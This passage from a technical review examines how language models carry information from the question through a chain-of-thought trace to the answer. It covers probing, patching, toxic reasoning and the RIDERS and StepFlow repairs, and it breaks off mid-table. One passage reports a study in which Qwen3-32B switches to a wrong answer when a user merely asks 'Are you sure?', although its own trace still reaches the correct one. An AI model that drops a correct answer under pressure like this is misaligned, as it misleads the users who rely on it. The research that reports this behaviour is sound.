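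Nguyen and colleagues also disabled the heads for all three choices, along with the corresponding reading heads, by setting their outputs to zero. This disabled about 3% of each model's heads, and the share of correct steps on the paper's own problems fell almost to zero. Disabling random heads did far less damage. On PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two established sets of logic problems, phi-4 fell to 35% and 41%, close to guessing, but it still wrote traces in the right format. Some of the damage may come from using zeros, which can push later vectors outside their normal range. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, though less.

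*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) found attention heads in models trained on deductive logic that put over 99% of their attention on the one earlier token needed to complete a rule or chain it to the next. These are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows heads in Qwen3-8B whose attention moves word by word along an earlier passage while the model copies it. That observation comes from a single ProofWriter problem, with no test of what happens without those heads.

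### Relations in the middle layers

To use a condition such as "gives away 5", a model needs the relation as well as the number. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layers where relations become independent of particular words. The researchers wrote sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth.

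Two interventions support this. In the first, Zhang, Shen and colleagues skipped one layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it before the model began to write. Skipping a middle layer changed the later layers' outputs during writing more than skipping an outer one did. So what the middle layers add to the question's vectors affects the written reasoning. The test measures only how much the outputs change, not whether the reasoning steps become wrong.

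The second intervention did measure accuracy, removing attention heads from Gemma 3 12B in a chosen order while the model solved school-level word problems. Accuracy fell fastest when the researchers started with heads that appeared to combine information from several sources, more slowly with random heads, and slowest with heads that appeared to pass information on unchanged. The score used to rank the heads is crude because it reduces each head's output to its length at every step.

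Five models from three families showed the same broad pattern, but "middle" describes the region only loosely, since it starts early in Qwen3-4B and is wider in Qwen3-14B. The region still overlaps with the layers where the probe in Llama 2 recognised linked words and where the heads in Llama-3.1-8B match rules to facts.

### When intermediate results appear

A trace can carry information to the answer only if the model hasn't already worked the answer out. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026; earlier version titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*), using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model copies "B = 2 + 3", writes "B = 5", substitutes to get "A = 1 + 5" and finishes with "A = 6".

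They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe before and after the trace begins, as a range over nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters:

| Value | Before the trace | During the trace or answer |
|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one addition | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, which needs two | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

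When the question stated a value directly, as in "B = 2", a probe could read it perfectly before the trace began. The models therefore store the numbers in the question but do most of the arithmetic while writing the trace. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value of an irrelevant variable never became easy to decode. The best probe reached 44% accuracy before the trace and 24% afterwards.

The models may still be able to calculate earlier than this timing suggests. When Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer with no written steps, it still got 78% of the problems right. Before the trace, the probes for B also did much better than those for A, which suggests that some of the work on the first sum had begun.

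They then patched the same model while holding the words of the trace fixed. Each patch replaced the vectors for one equation in four neighbouring layers, out of 28, with vectors from a different problem. Patches to the trace often changed the final answer, but patches to the question rarely did. Most of the links were short. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" just before it, and hardly at all on the original in the question. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5" and not on the copied sum, so the model probably reads the result instead of adding again. Because each patch covered four layers, the results locate the links more precisely by position in the text than by depth.

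The question still matters once the trace starts. Because the words of the trace are fixed, these patches measure only the question's direct effect. The question has its main effect when the model copies each equation before solving it, a link that Kudo and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. In some of the other model families, the question also had a weak direct effect on "B = 5".

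### From the trace to the answer

Models trained to reason write longer and less regular traces. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. These models write a reasoning trace and then a separate, self-contained answer. Their accuracy on MATH-500 was about 10 percentage points higher with the trace than when the prompt made them skip it.

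Averaged over all heads and layers, the answer tokens paid substantial attention to the trace and relatively little to the question. Part of the reason is that the questions were short and far from the answer. The heads that attended most to the trace were mainly in these layers:

| Model (layers) | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B (32) | 8 to 16 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| R1-Qwen-7B (28) | 14 to 22 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
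| R1-Qwen-1.5B (28) | 12 to 20 | 0.43 to 0.71 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. As the model writes its answer, the attention of such a head moves through the trace from beginning to end, often stopping near a word like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had begun to check its work or try another method. Sometimes it follows two or more solutions in parallel. Few of these heads are also induction heads or retrieval heads, which pick out relevant items from a long text. Some heads in the lowest layers attend to the trace just as strongly, but they spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and small words, so their high total attention mostly reflects the length of the trace.

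These heads can help find the source of an error. R1-Qwen-1.5B once dropped the constant −24 from an algebraic expression after writing "C is 0" in its trace. Average attention at that point fell mostly on nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier statement that the $r^3$ term was zero. The model had apparently confused that term with the constant, though nobody tested this explanation by intervening on the head.

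The same study did use activation patching on simpler questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, paired with the same question about a hexagon. The researchers aligned the ends of the two traces and swapped the residual vector of the token that states the result. In one example, this moved the logit difference by up to about half the gap between the two runs. Patching that token lost its effect in the middle layers, at about the same depth where patching the last token before the answer began to work. This suggests that the middle layers carry the result from the trace to the answer.

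Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that small changes to the trace can flip the answer. A shift of one half is borderline, though, because it may only leave the two answers tied. The effect was larger when the trace stated its result in the same "boxed" format as the answer, which may have let induction heads match the two. The team patched whole residual vectors rather than individual heads, so the reasoning-focus heads plausibly carry the result, but this has not been proven.

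*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a different balance of attention, with the final answer token putting 71% of its attention on the question and 29% on the trace. The study repeated the measurement with a shuffled trace to test how much the attention to the trace depends on its content. The gap between the real and shuffled versions was at most 6 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, 7 to 15 points in Qwen3-8B and 7 to 19 points in DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model seems to attend to the trace's position, almost regardless of what the trace contains. The balance probably also depends on the task. One of the tasks used here was judging the sentiment of a sentence, which a model can do without intermediate steps.

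### How much the later steps matter

Not every step of a trace affects the answer equally. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by changing the text. They put an error into step $k$, such as "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it, and asked for the answer. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival, scaled to make models comparable, the effect of the error is

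$$\text{NLDD}_k = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A value of 50 means the error halved the model's margin. A negative value means the error made the right answer more likely.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step where this effect peaks, leaving out the first step. They report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps add little or even do harm. Their table of results is less uniform:

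| Task (number of steps) | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems (8) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets (12) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step in two of the three models, so it had no later steps in which to decay. The paper's text also counts six steps for the word problems, while its table has eight, which changes the percentages.

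The method makes a late drop hard to interpret, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. An error at a late step leaves the correct earlier steps in place, and those may be enough to reach the answer. If the pens trace ended with "12 − 5 = 7. So 7 pens are left", an error in the last sentence might have little effect because the model can still read the 7 just before it. The drop would then reflect redundancy rather than a failure to carry information forward.

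Models also differ in how much they depend on the trace. On the word problems, the average effect of an error in the trace was 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, the averages were 21, 84 and −52, respectively. Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly and became more confident when its trace contained an error, so it probably gets much of the answer directly from the question.

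Ye and colleagues compared the vectors of clean and corrupted traces at a relative depth of 0.5 to see whether the models still represented the task beyond the horizon. The pattern of similarities between problems stayed about as stable after the horizon as before it. They conclude that the models keep track of the task without using that information for the answer. This part of the evidence is correlational because they didn't change the vectors.

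In their most striking example, a probe on Gemma recovered the number of open brackets 82% of the time in the bracket task, yet the model got none of the answers right. But the task is to name the next closing bracket, and the count doesn't reveal which type it should be, so Gemma may have stored the count without storing the answer.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also provides evidence against a fixed cut-off. It trained probes to predict which steps matter for the final answer, and they worked even before the model had written the later steps. The information was spread across layers and did not correlate with a step's relative position in the trace or with its length. A rule based on position alone, such as Ye and colleagues' suggestion that users could cut the last 15% to 30% of a chain, would risk removing steps that the answer depends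 on.

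## The loss of question information when short reasoning drifts

Writing out its reasoning can cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly when responding directly. In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this "toxic" chain of thought. They were the first to trace these errors to a loss of information from the question and to identify the layers where it happens.

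They examined the internals of Llama2-13B and Baichuan2-13B, two 40-layer models from 2023, as the models answered multiple-choice questions that need common sense and a few sentences of reasoning. The questions came from Winogrande, which gives two options per question, and CommonsenseQA, which gives five. In one Winogrande example, a test was hard for Samuel but easy for Randy, and the model has to choose which of them had failed to study for it.

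### Drifting traces and drifting answers

In the first kind of failure, rationale drift, the trace is factually correct but doesn't fit the question. When asked "What kind of status is the bald eagle given?", the model picks "protection" if it answers directly. If it reasons first, it writes that the bald eagle is a symbol of America and picks "america". The trace mentions the eagle but leaves out the word "status".

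In the second kind, answer drift, the trace is correct and fits the question, but the answer doesn't follow from it. For the question "Metal is used to make what?", the model picks "instruments" when it answers without reasoning first. With reasoning, its trace correctly mentions tools and machines, but it then picks "metal fabrication shop". Li and colleagues suspect that the model lost the "to make what" part of the question and copied "metal", which kept appearing in the trace.

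They took 1,000 questions from each collection and sorted the toxic cases by hand:

| Cause of the error | Winogrande | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting trace or answer | 71 | 48 |
| False statement in the trace | 16 | 17 |
| Faulty question | 2 | 21 |
| Other | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 90 | 89 |

Drift is the most common cause in both, but on CommonsenseQA it accounts for only 54% of cases. A model that outputs a false fact may still have processed the question correctly.

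### Flow from the question into the trace

To find out what goes missing in a drifting trace, Li and colleagues needed a correct trace for the same question. They gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked it for a reason, and discarded the bad ones by hand. They then put each trace after its question and scored the attention between them with integrated gradients, taking the model's loss on the trace as the quantity to explain. The flow in layer $\ell$ is

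$$\text{Flow}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in Q}\,\sum_{t \in C} s_{tj}^{(\ell)}$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the trace, $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $s_{tj}^{(\ell)}$ adds up the absolute scores of all heads in the layer. In both models and on both collections, less flowed from the question into drifting traces than into correct ones. The flow and the gap both peaked near layer 15. Raw attention weights gave a similar picture: most heads attended more to the question in the correct traces, with the largest differences again near layer 15.

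A hinted trace might draw more on the question simply because the model is justifying an answer it was given. To control for this, Li and colleagues also had the model write hinted traces for questions it had already reasoned through correctly. The hint changed the flow less on these questions than on those where the reasoning had drifted, so it can't explain the whole gap.

The control is an imperfect match. A hinted trace probably resembles the model's unaided one when the model got the question right, but on a drifting question the hint leads to text that the model would not have chosen. The gradient of the loss tends to be steeper on unlikely words. If only two words are plausible, the slope with respect to the difference between their logits is $1-p$ in size, where $p$ is the probability of the word in the trace, so it is ten times as steep at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. Because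 the method adds up absolute scores, steeper slopes can look like more flow. Dividing by the number of sentences instead of tokens also raises the scores of traces with long sentences.

A deeper problem is that the two traces are different texts. A trace about the eagle's status will attend to the word "status" more than a trace about America does. Up to the first word where the traces differ, the model has read the same text, so its vectors and attention weights are identical. The gap in attention can appear only after that word. The attribution scores can differ one step earlier, but only because they then concern a different next word. The comparison is good evidence that a trace draws less on the question after it starts to drift, but it can't show that drawing too little on the question caused the drift. To show that, researchers would have to strengthen the attention to "status" just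 before the traces diverge and see whether the model then writes something else.

Li and colleagues call the layers around 15 "shallow", but "lower middle" would be a better description in a 40-layer model. Layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.38, about where the heads in Llama-3.1-8B finish reading rules and start matching them to facts.

### Noise at the answer stage

For answer drift, Li and colleagues kept the question and trace fixed and studied the single pass that predicts the option. They added random noise to the output of the attention or MLP block in one layer, at one of four places: the question's text, its options, the trace, or the last token before the answer. If $P$ is the probability of the option the model chose, right or wrong, the effect of the noise is

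$$\text{DE} = \frac{P - P_{\text{noise}}}{P}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives an effect of 0.25.

Noise in the first attention layer at the question's text and options had a strong effect when the model answered correctly and a much weaker effect when the answer drifted. The MLP blocks showed no consistent difference between the two groups. In both, the sensitive sites were at the last token, in the lower layers and the final layer. Attribution scores from the question to the last token were also lower for drifting answers.

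Noise added at the question's positions in the first attention layer damages the stored vectors that every higher layer reads. Its effect therefore reflects how much the answer depends on the question through any route, and isn't evidence that the first layer loses the information. Since a trace can't alter the question's vectors, it can pull the answer away from the question only at later positions, and this test doesn't show which ones.

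The concentration in the first layer may come from the method. Li and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and noise of a fixed size usually has less effect in later layers, where the residual stream is larger. Noise also pushes vectors outside their normal range. Unlike the test of drifting traces, this experiment compares different questions, so the drifting group may contain harder or more oddly worded ones.

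The paper's summary, a loss "in the shallow attention layers", combines a gap near layer 15 for traces with a first-layer effect for answers. The gap is evidence about where the model reads the question, while the first-layer effect shows only that drifting answers depend less on the question.

### Two repairs

Li and colleagues built a repair for each kind of drift and called the combination RIDERS. Residual decoding changes how the model picks the words of its trace. At each step, it takes the 4 or 10 most likely next tokens and adds a bonus to each candidate's logit:

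$$\text{score}(c) = \text{logit}(c) + \omega \times \frac{\text{attention from } c \text{ to the question}}{\text{attention from } c \text{ to the whole input}}$$

It measures both amounts of attention in layer 15. As an invented example, suppose $\omega$ is 80, "symbol" has a logit of 20 and puts 10% of its attention on the question, and "protected" has a logit of 18 and puts 14% there. The scores are 28 and 29.2, so the model writes "protected". The bonus depends on a candidate's attention to the question after the candidate is added to the text, so it affects which word is chosen but not the information the model used to propose the candidates.

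In the second repair, serial-position swap, the model writes its trace as usual and then answers from a prompt that puts the question after the trace. The rationale is that models make better use of text near the end of a prompt. If the question has $L_q$ tokens and the trace has $L_c$, the swap moves the question $L_c$ tokens closer to the answer and the trace $L_q$ tokens further away. With a 30-token question and an 80-token trace, their combined distance from the answer falls by 50 tokens.

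Li and colleagues tested the repairs on five collections, adding HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PIQA to the first two. They report a "toxic rate", which is the share of a method's wrong answers on questions that the model gets right directly. These are the averages for Llama2-13B:

| Method | Accuracy | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59.8% | – |
| Ordinary reasoning | 60.4% | 37.1% |
| Residual decoding | 63.0% | 22.8% |
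| Serial-position swap | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Both repairs | 65.3% | 13.5% |

In the paper by Li and colleagues, accuracy is 5.5% higher than with direct answers and 4.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The abstract gives the 5.5% figure, but the text mistakenly describes it as the gain over chain-of-thought reasoning.

The settings for residual decoding differ between collections, with $\omega$ ranging from 80 to 160. All the results come from development sets, and if Li and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions, the gains are somewhat too high. Such tuning can't account for all of the improvement, because the swap has nothing to tune and adds 3.3 points by itself. Residual decoding took 2.6 times as long as ordinary decoding in a timing test with three candidates per step, fewer than in any of the accuracy tests.

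The benefit varies between models. Baichuan2-13B averaged 61.2% accuracy with direct answers and 59.8% with ordinary reasoning. The repairs raised its accuracy to 62.8%, only 1.6 points above direct answers. GPT-3.5 is a closed model, so Li and colleagues could apply only the swap. Its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 70.1% on Winogrande and from 70.6% to 72.1% on SocialIQA.

If the diagnosis is right, each repair should work best on its own kind of drift. Li and colleagues tested this on drifting cases from their hand-sorted set. The percentages they report fit only the very small groups in this table:

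| Repair | Winogrande traces (31) | Winogrande answers (23) | CommonsenseQA traces (30) | CommonsenseQA answers (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual decoding | 41.9% | 47.8% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| Serial-position swap | 58.1% | 78.3% | 46.7% | 92.3% |
| Both | 74.2% | 82.6% | 73.3% | 84.6% |

The swap does best on drifting answers, as predicted. The evidence for residual decoding is weaker. On Winogrande, decoding alone repaired less than the 50% of cases that picking an option at random would repair. Decoding did much better than chance on CommonsenseQA, where a random pick succeeds 20% of the time. But the swap also repaired 47% of the drifting traces there without changing their text. In those cases, the model probably answered from the question and ignored the trace.

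Li and colleagues also repeated the attribution tests and found that both repairs increased the flow from the question. This is a useful check that the repairs work as intended, but it adds little evidence that too little flow caused the errors, because one repair directly rewards attention to the question and the other moves the question closer.

### Answers change in both directions

The toxic rate counts only the answers that reasoning makes worse. On Winogrande, Llama2-13B scored 57.1% with direct answers and 56.7% with reasoning, with a toxic rate of 43.1%. With reasoning, it got 43.3% of questions wrong, and 43.1% of those, or 18.7% of all questions, were ones it had answered correctly without reasoning. It was therefore right both ways on 57.1 − 18.7 = 38.4% of questions. Reasoning corrected its answers on another 56.7 − 38.4 = 18.3%, nearly as many as it made wrong.

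The same arithmetic works for the other collections (all figures are percentages of all questions):

| Collection (options) | Reasoning, to wrong | Reasoning, to right | Both repairs, to wrong | Both repairs, to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (2) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 8.7 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| HellaSwag (4) | 19.0 | 19.1 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| SocialIQA (3) | 12.2 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
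| PIQA (2) | 15.4 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 13.1 |

If direct and reasoned answers were unrelated, the toxic rate would equal the direct accuracy, which is 57.1% on Winogrande. The actual rate is lower, but not by much. A model that knows the answer to 14% of two-option questions and guesses the rest at random, separately for each method, would score 57% with both. Between the direct and reasoned answers, 21.5% would change from right to wrong without any loss of information from the question. Many of the toxic cases on Winogrande could be near-guesses of this kind. Chance is a less likely explanation on CommonsenseQA, where the toxic rate is 28.8%, compared with the 66.8% expected if the answers were unrelated.

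The hand-sorted sample doesn't match the Winogrande figures either. At a rate of 18.7%, 1,000 questions should contain about 187 toxic cases, but Li and colleagues list only 90 and don't explain the difference. (On CommonsenseQA, they list 89, close to the expected 87.) They also report an average toxic rate of 32.8% for GPT-3.5, but the five rates behind that average are identical to those for Baichuan2-13B elsewhere in the paper. Another table lists GPT-3.5's rate on Winogrande as 48.8%, not 34.8%.

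The repairs reduce changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right on all five collections, which makes the reasoned answers more like the direct ones. A method that did not use the trace would have a toxic rate of zero by definition, so the fall in that rate from 37.1% to 13.5% exaggerates the benefit. There is still a real benefit on Winogrande, where the repaired method changed about 128 of 1,267 direct answers from wrong to right and 83 from right to wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

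Gains and losses from written reasoning are especially likely to cancel out on common-sense questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared 14 models on 20 datasets and found that written reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic. When the average gain is small, the choice of baseline matters a lot. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured the direct-answer baseline in two ways. On a question-answering benchmark where reasoning added a median of 0.7 points, switching from one baseline to the other changed which model gained more in 21% of model pairs.

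In newer models, too, reasoning helps on some prompts and hurts on others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested instruction following in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

A high toxic rate is even compatible with a large benefit from reasoning. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave 6,828 questions from the ScienceQA collection to two models:

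| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | To wrong | To right | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 10.9% | 28% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 70.1% | 83.1% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 44% |

The last column follows from their figures. Hunyuan-7B has about the same toxic rate as Llama2-13B on Winogrande, yet reasoning raised Hunyuan-7B's accuracy by 13 points. Its toxic rate is high partly because reasoning corrected so many of the old errors that new errors make up a large share of the remaining ones.

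### Another reason to put the question last

The swap may work without restoring any information the model had lost. In the usual order, the options come before the trace, so the causal mask keeps their vectors from containing any information about it. When the question and its options come last, their tokens can attend to the trace, and the model can begin to compare each option with the reasoning before it reaches the last token.

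Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a closely related problem in 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their reading-comprehension prompts contained a passage, a question and four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. The models hadn't forgotten the options, since they could repeat them at least as accurately when the passage came last.

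Several tests point to the causal mask instead. The gap almost disappeared in older kinds of model whose tokens can also read later text. With the passage last, accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage at all. Ok and Lee then intervened on the link between the options and the passage:

- With the passage first, they blocked the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. This is lower than with the passage last, so the block probably did some damage of its own.
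- With the passage last, they patched in option vectors from the better order, in the middle and upper layers. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
- They also repeated the options after the passage, which raised accuracy by 8.2 points without touching the model's internals.

In the swap, the trace takes the place of the passage. The parallel is inexact because Ok and Lee's passages contain evidence that the model hasn't seen before, while the model writes the trace itself. But both explanations predict that moving the question will help, so we can't tell from the swap's success which one is right. Blocking the moved question and options from attending to the trace would distinguish them. If the benefit comes only from having the question nearby, it should remain when that attention is blocked.

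Results on ProofWriter's logic problems also suggest that the repairs fix more than the toxic cases. Together, the two repairs raised Llama2-13B's accuracy from 56.8% to 78.2%. Toxic cases fell from 8.6% to 1.4% of the questions, which accounts for 7.2 of the 21.4 points gained. The other 14.2 points came from questions that the model also got wrong when it answered directly.

### The evidence since 2024

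*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, is the closest thing to a replication. The team checked 50 traces and their answers by hand from each of six datasets. In Llama2-13B, a correct trace led to a wrong answer in 13 of 300 cases, seven of them on Winogrande. In the newer Llama3.1-8B, this happened once. These samples include all questions, not just toxic ones, but they suggest that answer drift of the original kind had already become rare.

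The opposite mismatch, a faulty trace followed by the right answer, was more common. On logic problems, Llama3.1-8B produced it in 7 of 50 cases on ProofWriter and 17 of 50 on PrOntoQA. Luck might explain the ProofWriter cases, since 29 other faulty traces there led to wrong answers. Luck is a less plausible explanation on PrOntoQA, where only six faulty traces led to wrong answers.

In one example, the trace left out "Gary is quiet", a statement the model needed. Needed statements that were missing from the trace often ranked among the most influential on the answer by attribution score, which suggests that the model picked them up from the question when it answered. This supports the idea that a trace can lose part of the question, but the loss needn't be final, because the model can still read the question's vectors.

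In the same study, an attempt to restore the missing statements had at most a small effect on the answers. After the model first answered, the researchers added the three highest-scoring statements to the prompt as hints for a new trace. With these hints, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.0% on 500 ProofWriter problems and stayed at 95.0% on 400 PrOntoQA problems.

A mismatch between trace and answer does occur in larger, more recent models, but under different conditions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence. On two multiple-choice collections, the trace still reached the right answer in about half of the cases where the model first switched to a wrong one. In one case, after the model was asked only "Are you sure?", the trace again concluded that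 the answer was C, but the model answered D.

With reasoning switched off, the share fell to 13–15%, although the model gave in more often. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch. Part of the difference may be an artifact of the comparison, since a model without a separate trace has little text in which the right answer could still appear.

They also examined the next-token probabilities right after the trace. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the right option was still the most likely. The information had therefore reached the point where the answer begins, and something later overrode it. Loss of the question is unlikely to be the cause, because every challenge restated the question in full. Some of the challenges also suggested a wrong answer, and the traces often mentioned it. When the researchers made the model answer again to match the conclusion of its trace,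 accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell. They attributed the drop to the wrong option's presence in the trace.

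## Two breaks in the flow of long reasoning traces

Li and colleagues' residual decoding changes which word a model picks, but not what information the model takes from the question. In work published in July 2026, Xu and colleagues changed how information is taken from the question in models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. They compared correct and wrong traces layer by layer, found two places where the flow of information seems to break, and designed a repair for each. They used five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and three models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Each writes a reasoning trace and then a summary that gives the answer.

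### From tokens to steps

Xu and colleagues' measure, Step-Saliency, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's per-token loss with respect to that weight. For every token $t$ and earlier token $k$ in a layer, they take the absolute value of this product and average it over the heads. They then divide by the total for $t$, so that its scores $\tilde s_{tk}$ sum to one.

Next they split the text into the question, the steps of the trace and the summary, using line breaks and the ends of sentences to find the steps. The influence of segment $i$ on a later segment $j$ is the average score over all pairs of their tokens:

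$$M_{ji} = \frac{1}{n_j\,n_i}\sum_{t \in j}\,\sum_{k \in i} \tilde s_{tk}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of tokens. Suppose a step of two tokens follows a question of four. If the first token puts 0.3 of its score on the question and the second puts 0.1, the block for that pair is 0.4 / (2 × 4) = 0.05.

Li and colleagues' flow score is biased towards unlikely words. Dividing each token's scores by their total avoids this bias, because a steeper gradient raises all of a token's scores by about the same factor and leaves their shares of the total nearly unchanged.

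Averaging also makes a step's score with itself depend on the step's length. If the tokens of an $n$-token step put a share $p$ of their score on the step itself, the average for the step's block with itself is $p/n$. With a share of 0.4, a 20-token step gets 0.02 and a 40-token step gets 0.01. Wrong traces could therefore score higher on the current step just because their steps are shorter, and the paper doesn't compare step lengths.

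### What differs in wrong traces

In the bottom quarter of the layers, correct traces keep a visible link to the question and draw on several earlier steps, while wrong traces draw mostly on the current step and its neighbours, a pattern Xu and colleagues call Shallow Lock-in. In the pens problem, these layers would draw mostly on the "12" the model has just written and too little on the "5" in the question.

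In the second pattern, Deep Decay, the influence of the trace weakens with depth across the top quarter of the layers. This happens for all traces, but faster for wrong ones. The summary of a wrong trace draws mainly on its own words and the last few steps, while the summary of a correct trace still draws on several earlier steps.

The paper says these patterns reliably separate wrong traces from correct ones. It supports this with maps and with average curves for three models, but doesn't report how often the measure would classify a single trace correctly. As in Li and colleagues' work on short traces, the wrong and correct traces also contain different text, so the patterns may result from the error.

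Two other studies make this a serious possibility. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures begin early and that the model then writes many more segments consistent with its first mistake, so an average over a wrong trace mostly describes this later text. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that wrong traces on AIME 2024 were in a state of heavy revision at the very end about 10% of the time, compared with less than 2% for correct ones. A model that is revising its last few steps is likely to draw on them.

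### Moving attention back to the question

The first repair, Odds-Equal Bridge, sets a minimum for the question's share of attention while the model writes its trace. It works on every head in the bottom quarter of the layers. If the question has $n_Q$ tokens and the trace so far has $n_C$, the minimum is

$$\tau = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_Q}{n_Q + n_C}},\; \tau_{\max}\right)$$

with $\tau_{\max}$ set to 0.15 by default. For a question of 150 tokens, the minimum stays at 0.15 until the trace reaches about 6,500 tokens, and falls to 0.10 by 15,000.

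When a head's attention to the question is below the minimum, the repair adds one constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of all question tokens and another to those of all trace tokens. This is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that reaches the target and leaves attention to other text unchanged.

Suppose a head puts 0.02 of its attention on the question, 0.88 on the trace and 0.10 elsewhere, and the target for the question is 0.20. The trace must then fall to 0.70. The two constants are

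$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} = \ln 10 \approx 2.3, \qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.88} \approx -0.23$$

The softmax turns an added constant into a multiplication, so every question token gets 10 times its old weight and every trace token gets about 0.8 times. The weight of a "5" in the question, for example, rises from 0.015 to 0.15. If the target were the default limit of 0.15, the constant for the question would be 2.0.

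While the model writes the summary, the trace takes the question's place and the same procedure guarantees it a minimum share of attention.

The repair addresses only half of Shallow Lock-in. It lowers attention to all trace tokens by the same factor, so the current step keeps its advantage over earlier steps. Yet Xu and colleagues say the repair kept an earlier derivation visible in a problem from AIME 2024, where the unmodified model derived the term $36\sin\theta$, dropped it when adding up, and answered 593 instead of 540. The lost term was in the trace, where the repair lowers attention.

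Another difficulty arises in GPT-OSS-20B, where every other layer can attend only to the last 128 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). After the first few sentences of a trace, those layers can no longer attend to the question, and no finite constant can change that. The repair can therefore act on the question in only about half of the layers it targets.

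### Carrying a residue between steps

The second repair, Step Momentum Injection, works in the top quarter of the layers. When a step ends, it averages the value vectors $v_k$ of that step's tokens and adds a small multiple of the average to the hidden vector $h$ of the next step's first token:

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha}{n_i}\sum_{k \in i} v_k, \qquad \alpha = 0.06$$

If three tokens have 1, 2 and 3 in one coordinate of their value vectors, the average is 2 and the repair adds 0.12 in that coordinate. The repair runs at 50 to 200 boundaries in a typical trace.

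Each addition carries information from the previous step but almost none from earlier steps, because the altered token is only one of many in the next average, which is multiplied by 0.06 again. The value vectors also haven't passed through the attention layer's output matrix, so later layers may not be able to use the information in them.

According to the paper's appendix, the injection happens only at boundaries inside the trace. Deep Decay is mainly a weak link between the trace and the summary, but only the first repair acts there, in the lowest layers.

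### Results

Xu and colleagues call the pair of repairs StepFlow. The table shows accuracy with and without StepFlow on four of their six benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. GPT-OSS appears twice because it has settings for how much it reasons.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
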